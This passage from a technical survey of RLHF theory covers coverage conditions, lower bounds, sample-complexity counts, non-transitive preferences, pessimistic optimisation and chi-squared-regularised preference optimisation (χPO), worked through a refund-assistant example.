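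This result has two possible explanations. Each check may add 0.5 to the reward, in which case the assistant should do both. Or each may subtract 0.5, perhaps because customers hate delays, in which case it should do neither. The judges would split evenly either way, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show which explanation is right. Any policy a learning method chooses has a normalised regret of at least 0.5 under one of the two explanations. Yet each choice appears in half the data at its step, so the per-step coefficient of the best policy is 2.

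Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound that formalizes this kind of difficulty. For any $C>1$ and any task length of at least two steps, every learning method has an expected loss of at least a constant times $\min\{C-1,\,1\}$ on some problem whose per-step coefficient for the best policy is at most $C$. The bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so more data of the same kind would not help. It holds even when the true reward is a sum of separate rewards for each step.

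The courier example is difficult because the two checks never occur together. If the shop had decided on each check by a separate coin flip, some conversations would include both and others neither, and comparing those would resolve the difficulty. When choices are independent and rewards add up over the steps, the requirement can be much milder than the trajectory coefficient implies.

To capture this, Zhan and colleagues use a coefficient that depends on the candidate reward functions. Each candidate has some error in the difference between the target policy's return and the average return in the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio, among all candidates, of this error to the candidate's root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. For 20 independent, evenly split choices, it can reach about 724 if any function of the whole trajectory is a candidate, but it is at most $\sqrt{10}$,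 or about 3.2, if the reward must add up over the steps.

Without that kind of structure, dependence on the trajectory coefficient is unavoidable. For problems where this coefficient is at most $C$, Zhan and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected loss is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\}$$

For a small fixed loss, the number of comparisons must therefore grow roughly in proportion to $C$. The same paper's pessimistic algorithm nearly matches this rate.

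In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) train a policy against a reward function chosen to give the policy a low score while staying close to the fitted reward model. This avoids optimising over all plausible reward functions, which is intractable for large models, but their guarantee still assumes a bounded trajectory coefficient.

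Designers can avoid the need for trajectory coverage by asking judges to compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this feedback that requires the data to cover the states and actions of the best policy, along with the alternative actions in those states. But it assumes that judges compare the long-run value of each action if the assistant acts optimally afterwards, so a judge would have to know how much a call to the courier will help later in the conversation. The guarantee also requires near-ties between actions to be rare, as in the margin condition that Li and colleagues use.

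### Preferences that no reward explains

All of these results assume that the judges' choices reflect an underlying reward, but real preferences may not fit one. In a group with mixed preferences, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards produces that cycle.

Without a reward there may be no best response, so researchers look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. They call it a minimax winner. Let $\ell(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability that judges prefer $\pi$'s response to that of $\pi'$, minus the probability of the reverse. The duality gap measures how far a policy $\hat\pi$ is from being a minimax winner:

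$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi}\ell(\pi,\hat\pi)-\min_{\pi}\ell(\hat\pi,\pi)$$

The two terms contribute equally, because one policy's advantage is the other's disadvantage. The gap is therefore twice the advantage of the strongest rival.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, single-policy coverage is enough for pessimistic methods, so the data need to cover only the comparator policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough for general preferences. They construct two problems that differ only in the judges' preferences. In each, the data cover a minimax winner, which gives every response less than three times as often as it appears in the data. The learner also knows that one of the two sets of preferences is correct. Yet for every sample size and every algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the problems.

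A gap of 1/8 is modest, since the strongest rival wins about 53% of the time, but it matters because it never shrinks as the data grow. The labels in this theorem are sampled from the judges' actual preferences, so the result is separate from the lower bounds for biased feedback.

A simple example shows where the missing information lies. Suppose the refund assistant can ask for a photo, ask for a receipt or offer a voucher. The data contain only the first two responses, in equal numbers, and judges split evenly between them. There are two possibilities for the voucher:

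- Judges always prefer the voucher to the receipt request, but prefer the photo request to the voucher 75% of the time. Always asking for a photo is then a minimax winner.
- The photo and receipt requests swap places, and always asking for a receipt is a minimax winner.

Either winner has a coefficient of only 2, but the data look the same in both cases. The safest policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and some rival still beats it 58% of the time.

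If a reward explained the judges' choices, neither possibility could arise. An even split would mean that the photo and receipt requests had equal rewards, so the voucher would do equally well against both. General preferences have no such common scale, so to show that a policy is a minimax winner, the data must include comparisons between its responses and those of every serious competing policy.

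Huang, Zhan and colleagues do prove a positive result under a stronger condition, called unilateral coverage. It requires the data to cover every pair in which one response comes from the minimax winner and the other from any rival policy. If the rivals include, for each possible response, a policy that always gives it, the coverage coefficient is again at least $N$, the number of possible responses. A more flexible version of their bound requires coverage only of rivals close to the reference policy and adds a separate term for any greater advantage that a more distant rival could gain.

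## Counting the labels a guarantee needs

Even when the data cover the right responses, a guarantee needs enough labels. Its sample complexity is the number of labels that is enough or, in a lower bound, the number that every method needs. When the labels are comparisons, the calculation starts with how well a reward model predicts the judges' choices, because designers observe only those choices.

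### How comparisons rule out a wrong reward

If a finite list of candidate reward functions includes the true one, maximum likelihood selects a false candidate only if that candidate gives the judges' choices at least as high a probability as the true reward does.

The chance of that depends on how much their predictions differ. For one pair of responses, let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers the first under the true reward, and $q$ the probability under a false candidate. Let $h$ be the average, over the pairs in the data, of

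$$1-\sqrt{pq}-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

Statisticians call this the squared Hellinger distance. For a single choice, the square root of the ratio of the false candidate's probability to the true candidate's averages $1-h$. For $n$ independent comparisons, the product of these square roots averages $(1-h)^n$. The false candidate's likelihood is at least as high as the true candidate's only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $(1-h)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-hn}$.

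With $M$ false candidates, all at a distance of at least $h$, the chance that any of them wins or ties is at most $M e^{-hn}$. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n=\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{h}$$

In the refund case, suppose the only false candidate scores paying unchecked at 1.1 instead of 0. If each comparison shows two independent draws from the data, only about 0.2% of comparisons pair an unchecked payment with something else, so $h$ is about 0.00007. Ruling out this candidate with 95% confidence takes about 43,000 comparisons, of which about 85 are informative. A million false candidates, each as hard to rule out, would raise this only to about 240,000. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller adds only about 66,000 comparisons, with one false candidate or a million.

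A reward model with adjustable weights has infinitely many settings, so theorists group together settings that predict nearly the same choices and count the groups. For a weighted sum of $k$ fixed features, Zhan and colleagues show that the logarithm of this count grows in proportion to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, so $k$ takes the place of $\log M$. But a network with a billion weights stored in 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. A bound based on that count is useless without tens of billions of labels.

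By the same argument, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted candidate's $h$ is at most $\log(M/\delta)/n$. The mean squared error in the predicted choice probabilities is at most $2h$, so the root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{2\log(M/\delta)/n}$. This bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

### Why near-certain preferences reveal little about size

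Regret depends on rewards, not choice probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the reward difference grows. Its slope at a difference of $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, and the reciprocal of the slope is $\kappa = e^{z}+2+e^{-z}$. A small change in probability therefore corresponds to a change in reward difference about $\kappa$ times as large. If judges compare one pair of responses $n$ times, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$.

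| Reward difference | Judge prefers the better response | $\kappa$ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

In each of the last two rows, judges pick the worse response about 100 times in total. These rare reversals carry nearly all the information about the size of the difference.

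A general theorem has to allow for the largest possible difference, $R$. From here on, $\kappa$ means its value at $R$. An error in a reward difference is then at most $\kappa$ times the error in the choice probability, so the root-mean-square error in reward differences is at most

$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

Keeping this below a fixed level requires $n$ to grow with $\kappa^2$, or roughly $e^{2R}$, whereas the values in the last column of the table grow only with $\kappa$. The proof gives a looser bound than necessary because it does not account for observed frequencies being much less noisy near 99% than near 50%.

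### What each factor in the theorem means

Zhan and colleagues follow this route and then use coverage to turn the reward error into a loss. Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any chosen comparator policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_r^2\;\kappa^2\;\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}$$

The factor $C_r$ is the coverage coefficient from the previous section that depends on the candidate reward functions. Its square is at most the trajectory coefficient if the theorem's reference distribution is one of the two that supplied the responses. If the comparator is the reference distribution, $C_r$ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that generated that half of the data.

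$\mathcal N$ is the number of groups needed to represent the class of reward functions. The groups become finer as $n$ grows, which adds a logarithm of $n$ to the number of labels required. The constant $c$ is the same for every problem, but the theorem does not give its value.

The theorem assumes that the judges follow a known choice curve, that the true reward is in the class and that all rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum. It also assumes that the transition function is known. If designers have to estimate it too, the bound gains a second term, which grows with the number of steps and the largest total reward.

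If the comparator for the refund assistant is the policy that always asks for evidence, then $C_r^2$ is at most $1/0.9$, or 1.11, and $\kappa^2$ is about 26. With a logarithm of 20 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the theorem requires about $57{,}000\,c$ comparisons. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate matches the worst-case lower bound for trajectory coverage, so it isn't a weakness of the proof.

### A worked cost

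Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that keeps the policy close to the data. The number of comparisons that suffices is of order

$$n \approx \frac{V^2\,e^{4R}\,C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{t^2}$$

Here $t$ is the allowed loss against a comparator policy with coverage coefficient $C$. The range of rewards is $R$, and the number of candidate policies is $|\Pi|$. A candidate policy's implicit reward is the reward function for which that policy would be the best choice under the method's objective. $V$ limits how much the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt can differ.

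With $R=1$, $V=2$, $C=10$, a logarithmic term equal to 20 and $t=0.1$, the formula gives $4 \times 54.6 \times 10 \times 20 / 0.01$, or about 4.4 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 million |
| $\delta$ a hundred times smaller | 5.4 million |
| $t$ from 0.1 to 0.05 | 17 million |
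| $C$ from 10 to 100 | 44 million |
| $R$ from 1 to 2 | 240 million |
| $R$ from 1 to 5 | 39 trillion |

Raising $R$ to 5 multiplies the exponential factor by about nine million. The last row isn't quite realistic, because $V$ can't stay at 2 when true rewards differ by up to 5. But if $V$ and $t$ both grow in proportion to $R$, which keeps the allowed loss at a tenth of the range, their effects cancel and the total is still 39 trillion.

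Designers cannot reduce $R$ by changing the units, because the Bradley-Terry model ties the units to the judges' consistency. If judges prefer one response to another 99.9% of the time, the rewards differ by 6.9.

These figures are sufficient for the guarantee, but training may need fewer labels in practice. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, far fewer than the formula requires, and developers found the result useful. The formula covers the hardest problem that fits its assumptions, so it doesn't predict how well a smaller dataset will work. Its figures can also be too low for large models. At 95% confidence, a logarithm of 20 corresponds to only about 24 million candidate policies, far fewer than the possible settings of a language model's weights.

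The number of comparisons also depends on the proof and the method. With the same coverage, logarithm and allowed loss, the theorem by Zhan and colleagues gives a bound of about 520,000 comparisons instead of 4.4 million, though its method is hard to compute. For linear rewards, they also compare their bound with the earlier one by Zhu and colleagues. The exponent in the earlier bound is four times the product of the caps on weights and features, while theirs is twice the largest reward. If the product and the largest reward are both 5, the smaller exponent alone lowers the bound by a factor of about 22,000.

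### Choosing comparisons that stay informative

The exponential factor is unavoidable when every comparison is lopsided. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 5.5, and judges only ever compare them with a worthless response whose reward is 0. Each good response wins more than 99% of the time, so judges need to make about 12,700 comparisons before the estimated gap between the good responses is twice its standard error. If they compare the two directly, they need about 70.

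Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this observation into an algorithm that collects new labels during training. In each of about $R$ stages, judges compare responses from the policy in training with those from a fixed opponent. The policy produced by one stage becomes the opponent in the next. The algorithm also favours reward functions under which the policy would often beat the opponent, which encourages the policy to try responses whose quality is still uncertain.

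A weak opponent is still useful at first. If the best response would beat it almost every time, a policy that wins nearly as often must be clearly better than the opponent. Each stage therefore improves the opponent's reward by a roughly constant amount. Chen and colleagues show in a lemma that once no response from the policy has a reward more than 1 above the opponent's, the shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times the shortfall in the win rate.

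Their theorem requires a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{t^2}$$

up to logarithms, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The power $R^7$ replaces the exponential, but it is not always smaller. At $R=5$ it is about 78,000, compared with 22,000 for $e^{2R}$, while at $R=10$ it is 10 million, compared with 485 million. Since both bounds omit constants, the improvement is certain only for large reward ranges.

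The theorem requires judges to be available throughout training, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed dataset. It also assumes realizability and that each choice probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. An extension replaces this linear form with a general measure of complexity. The best policy must also not be too far from the reference policy.

The experiments support the idea more strongly than they support the size of the saving. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model standing in for human judges. On held-out prompts, their method won 73.3% of comparisons with the starting model, against 72.4% for online training without deliberate exploration. In a separate test of the ordinary method, the win rate after three rounds was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and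 89.4% when one always came from the original model. In the second case, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds, as one would expect from the flat curve.

### A faster rate for a different target

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate applies to ordinary regret. In practice, developers often maximise reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

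$$J_\eta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. A larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty. The best policy for this target multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\eta r^*(x,a)}$ and rescales them to sum to 1, so the policy changes smoothly with the reward.

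Because of this smoothness, small errors cause little loss: near its maximum, a smooth curve falls by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the maximum. At $\eta=1$, a reward error with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the penalised value by only about 0.005. The squared reward error shrinks like $1/n$, so the loss does too, and halving the loss takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many.

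Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove such a rate for ordinary maximum likelihood followed by KL-regularised optimisation, without pessimism. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_0\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{t}$$

where $C_0$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. If the data come from that policy, $C_0$ is 1. With $\eta=1$, a logarithm of 20 and $t=0.1$, about 24,000 comparisons suffice, constants included. With $\eta=5$ the number is about 360 million, so the exponential in the reward range has reappeared as an exponential in $\eta$.

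The loss here is also relative to the best penalised policy, which may be far from the best policy. For the refund assistant at $\eta=1$, the best penalised policy still refuses 6% of requests and has an ordinary regret of 0.03. A policy within $t$ of the best penalised value has an ordinary regret of at most $t$ plus the best policy's KL divergence divided by $\eta$. If the best response has a reference probability of one in a million, that divergence is 13.8. Keeping the second term to 0.1 would then require an $\eta$ of 138, and the exponential factor would exceed $10^{120}$. The fast rate is therefore valuable to developers who want the penalised target itself, but it doesn't ensure low ordinary regret from few labels when the best response is rare.

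### When the best response wins by a margin

A clear gap between the best and second-best responses makes small reward errors harmless, so more labels help only by reducing the chance of a large error. That chance falls exponentially with the number of labels.

In the refund calculation, the false candidate has a regret of 1 and is selected with probability at most $e^{-0.00007n}$. An expected regret of at most 0.1 therefore takes about 33,000 comparisons, 0.01 takes 66,000 and 0.001 takes 98,000. Each tenfold improvement adds about 33,000 comparisons, whereas under the $1/\sqrt n$ rate it would multiply the number by a hundred.

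*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) extends this argument to infinite classes of reward functions. The theorem measures only the loss from choosing the response that the reward model ranks highest. The number of comparisons needed grows with $\log(1/t)$. The theorem requires realizability, an exact fit, comparisons drawn from the reference policy, and a compact class of reward functions. Its main extra assumption is a margin that applies to every reward function in the fitted class, not just the true one.

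That assumption is very demanding. If two settings of a network's weights select different best responses to a prompt, changing one setting continuously into the other must at some point produce a tie for best response, which the assumption forbids. An ordinary network with continuously variable weights therefore satisfies the assumption only if all its settings select the same best responses to every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn about which response to choose. A finite list of well-separated reward functions can satisfy it.

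The constants can also greatly overstate the number of labels needed. For the class that contains only the true refund reward and the false one, the constants in Kang's theorem give about 27 billion comparisons for each tenfold improvement, whereas the direct calculation gives 33,000.

Kang ran a simulation with six possible actions, generating random problems until the 47th had a smallest gap of at least 0.2. Over 200 repetitions, exponential decay fitted the average regret better ($R^2 = 0.875$ on a logarithmic scale) than decay proportional to $1/n$ ($R^2 = 0.656$). The true reward had a margin, but the fitted class included a function that gives every action the same score, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The simulation therefore suggests that fast learning can occur outside those assumptions, but it doesn't test the theorem.

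For comparisons of single actions, Zhan and colleagues use a weaker margin condition that allows some near-ties, like the one in the earlier bound on harm. If its exponent is $\beta$, the loss shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$. This is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ when $\beta=2$ and the slower $n^{-1/3}$ when $\beta=1$. A strict gap corresponds to infinite $\beta$ and gives $1/n$.

Comparing single actions can also shrink the exponential factor in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, total rewards can differ by up to 20, and $\kappa^2$ is about $2\times10^{17}$ when judges compare whole trajectories. If no single action changes the best achievable long-run value by more than 1, the factor for comparing single actions is only about 26. This reduction depends on judges being able to assess an action's long-run value.

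### Features that the training prompts cover

Another way to reduce the number of labels is to avoid needing more of them for every dimension of the feature space. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that any new response's features are nearly a combination of directions in which the training data already vary, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. For linear rewards and a KL-regularised target, they prove a bound on the loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, that does not explicitly depend on the number of features.

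This does not lower the number of human comparisons, because the analysis assumes the true rewards are available, and $n$ counts training prompts. The analysis covers only the optimisation step, so any error in a fitted reward model would be additional.

The hidden constant also depends on how unevenly the features vary. It can be very large if some directions barely vary in the data, and it may grow with the number of features. Reaching the stated rate can also take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' result requires about $n^2$ steps of full gradient ascent, or about $n^4$ steps if each step uses one random prompt. With 1,000 prompts, that is about a million steps or a trillion steps, respectively.

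### The claimed trilemma

In all these counts, the judges provide information about a single reward. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no RLHF system can be representative of a diverse population, robust to attacks and changes in its environment, and tractable at the same time. They call this the alignment trilemma.

They define representativeness as requiring a policy's estimated value to be within $\varepsilon$ of its average value across the population. Robustness requires that average value to stay above a threshold $V_{\min}$ under at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of perturbations. (The meanings of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ here are specific to these definitions.) Tractability requires the numbers of samples and operations to grow only polynomially. For $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 and $\delta$ below 0.001, they claim that the number of operations must grow at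 least as fast as $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of context dimensions.

The definitions are too weak to imply this on their own, because estimating an average does not become harder as the population grows. If people rate one policy on a scale from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 38,000 people gives its average rating to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. About 142,000 people are enough to do this for a billion candidate policies at once, if each person rates every policy. The estimated average can also be accurate for a policy that ignores a minority, so the definition does not capture the diversity that motivates the argument.

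A system that refuses every request even meets all three definitions if people value refusal at 0.5 under every perturbation and $V_{\min}$ is 0.5. A survey of 38,000 people makes the estimate representative, the policy is perfectly robust, and the computation is trivial. An impossibility result therefore needs a further condition, such as a threshold that only useful policies can reach.

The number of labels needed could plausibly grow exponentially in a stricter version of the problem. Thirty yes-or-no features describe about a billion contexts. If people's values in one context reveal nothing about their values in another, designers need labels from each. But if value is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, designers need to learn only 31 numbers. Similarly, separate guarantees for 200 groups of people need about 200 times as many comparisons as one guarantee, or 880 million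 at 4.4 million each. The number grows exponentially only if designers want a separate guarantee for every combination of many characteristics and labels from one group reveal nothing about the values of another.

Robustness can also be hard for computational reasons. Sahoo and colleagues point out that finding the worst perturbation is intractable in general, and more labels would not change that. Their definition of robustness, however, concerns a share of perturbations rather than the single worst one, so a tester could check a finished policy by drawing perturbations at random. The tester would need to be able to measure the policy's average value under each perturbation. If about 3,000 draws produce no failure, the failure rate is below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

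The paper's estimates of data needs are also rough. It estimates that current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000 samples and that true global representation would need 10 million to 100 million, but InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts already exceeded the first range. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on these numbers. Developers can limit the set of values they try to represent, or test against about a hundred realistic scenarios instead of every conceivable one, as long as they disclose what they have left out.

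## Restricting the optimiser so that less coverage suffices

An unrestricted optimiser may return any policy, so a guarantee made in advance needs data that cover every policy. Designers who cannot collect such data can restrict the optimiser instead, for example by penalising policies that move too far from the data. With a suitable restriction, the data need to cover only the comparator policy.

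### Pessimism

Pessimism means scoring a policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. The change-of-measure bound provides such a value. If the root-mean-square reward error is at most $\varepsilon_2$, a policy's true return is at least

$$L(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon_2$$

A pessimistic optimiser maximises $L$ instead of $\hat J$. The earlier reward model, which gives correct scores to asking for evidence and refusing but gives paying unchecked a score of 1.1, has an $\varepsilon_2$ of 0.035.

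| Policy | Predicted return | Allowance for error | Lowest plausible return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Always pay unchecked | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary optimiser would pay every claim, whereas a pessimistic one would ask. If the pessimistic optimiser could also randomise between actions, it would pay claims unchecked about 0.4% of the time.

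The proof that pessimism works takes one line. For any comparator policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})\;\ge\;J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-2\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})}\;\varepsilon_2$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ never exceeds the true return, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises $L$. The last allows for the reward model underrating the comparator by $\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})}\,\varepsilon_2$, in addition to the equal amount that $L$ subtracts. The bound doesn't depend on the learned policy's coefficient, $C(\hat\pi)$. The policy of always asking has a coefficient of 1.11, so the regret here is at most 0.07. Without pessimism, the bound has to allow for a policy with a coefficient of 1,000, which makes it 1.1, too large to be useful.

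Designers need an upper bound on $\varepsilon_2$ to use this method. If their bound is too low, the proof no longer applies, and if it is far too high, the optimiser stays close to the data and learns little. The pessimistic methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues are impractical for large language models because they search over all the reward functions that fit the labels. Developers therefore usually penalise the policy's distance from the reference policy, which is much easier to compute.

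### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where $\beta$ takes the place of the earlier $1/\eta$. The best policy for a reward model $\hat r$ is therefore

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z(x)$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. The penalised policy can therefore make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. It comes close to this limit when a very rare response scores $R$ and nearly everything else scores 0. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the factor is about 485 million.

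Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a mixed penalty, $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. Let $w$ be the ratio $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)$. Setting the derivative of the penalised return to zero gives

$$\hat r(x,a)=\beta\,(w+\log w)+Z'(x)$$

with a different constant $Z'(x)$ for each prompt. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response to each prompt has a ratio of at most 1, and its $w+\log w$ is at most 1. No other response can exceed that by more than $R/\beta$, because scores differ by at most $R$. The largest ratio is therefore at most $1+R/\beta$, which is 21 in the same example.

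The table shows how often each penalty lets the refund assistant pay unchecked when the reward model gives that action 1.1.

| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 10% |

A developer could instead keep the KL penalty and choose a larger $\beta$. That works here because the reference policy is already good. When the reference policy is mediocre, a large $\beta$ also prevents useful changes. In the four-action problem with 100 comparisons, the reference policy takes a middling action half the time, and the reward model has swapped the values of a rare good action and a rare bad one. At $\beta=0.109$, the KL-penalised policy takes the bad action half the time and earns 0.25 less than always taking the middling action. The mixed penalty limits the bad action to 3% and the loss to 0.04. If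 someone who knows the true rewards picks the best $\beta$ for each penalty, the loss is 0.08 with the KL penalty and 0.02 with the mixed penalty.

So in this small problem a well-chosen KL penalty works tolerably well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a more complex problem in which the KL-based method converges exponentially more slowly than theirs, even when each uses its best $\beta$.

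### Why the chi-squared penalty fits the error

The chi-squared divergence is $C(\pi)-1$, so penalising it amounts to penalising the coverage coefficient. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon_2\;\le\;\beta\,C(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon_2^2}{4\beta}$$

because the right-hand side minus the left is the square of $\sqrt{\beta C(\pi)}-\varepsilon_2/(2\sqrt\beta)$. The penalty $\beta\,C(\pi)$ therefore covers the possible overestimate of every policy, apart from a constant that does not depend on the policy. Maximising $\hat J(\pi)-\beta\,C(\pi)$ is a form of pessimism, and the same argument as before gives

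$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})}\;\varepsilon_2+\beta\,C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})+\frac{\varepsilon_2^2}{4\beta}$$

The middle term is large when the penalty is strong, because the penalty holds the optimiser back from the comparator, and the last term is large when the penalty is weak, because the optimiser can then exploit errors. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon_2/\big(2\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})}\big)$ balances the two and brings the total to $2\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})}\,\varepsilon_2$, the same as for exact pessimism.

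A KL penalty cannot replace $C(\pi)$ in this argument, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities. Suppose a policy gives a particular response half the time, and that response has a reference probability of one in a million. The policy's KL divergence is only 6.2, but its coverage coefficient is 250,000. At $\beta=0.05$ the KL penalty is 0.31. If the reward model wrongly scores that response at 1 and everything else at 0, switching to this policy raises the predicted return by 0.5, which is more than the penalty. A chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$ would be 12,500.

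### The χPO algorithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Developers can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy until it predicts the judges' choices well.

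χPO does the same with the mixed penalty, so $\phi(z)=z+\log z$ replaces the logarithm. The algorithm minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\!\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+\mid x_i)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)\right]\right)$$

where $\mathrm{clip}_{2R}$ cuts off values outside the range from $-2R$ to $2R$. The KL part is there for a technical reason. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula then no longer recovers their rewards. Any positive weight on the KL part, up to the full weight, prevents this and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

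The theorem has the same three terms as the derivation above. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all comparator policies at once,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;c\left(s\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})}+\beta\,C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})+\frac{s^2}{\beta}\right),\qquad s=V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

With the best $\beta$, this leads to the count of 4.4 million comparisons in the earlier worked example. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

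- The judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy.
- The class of policies, $\Pi$, contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This is a form of realizability.
- The limit $V$ on differences in implicit reward holds for every policy in the class.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coefficient, which designers may not know. Setting $\beta$ equal to $s$ avoids this problem, but the bound then grows with $C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})$ instead of its square root. For a comparator with a coefficient of 100, the sum of the three terms is about 3.7 times what it would be with the best $\beta$.

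### Summaries and chatbots

Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the figures are averages over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
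| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The top row is a standard setting for DPO, and there the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that its win rate falls less when developers train for too long or set the penalty too low. At $\beta=0.005$, part of that advantage arises because the mixed penalty is stronger than the KL penalty at the same $\beta$. χPO's win rate also fell with long training, to 48.0% after four epochs at $\beta=0.05$.

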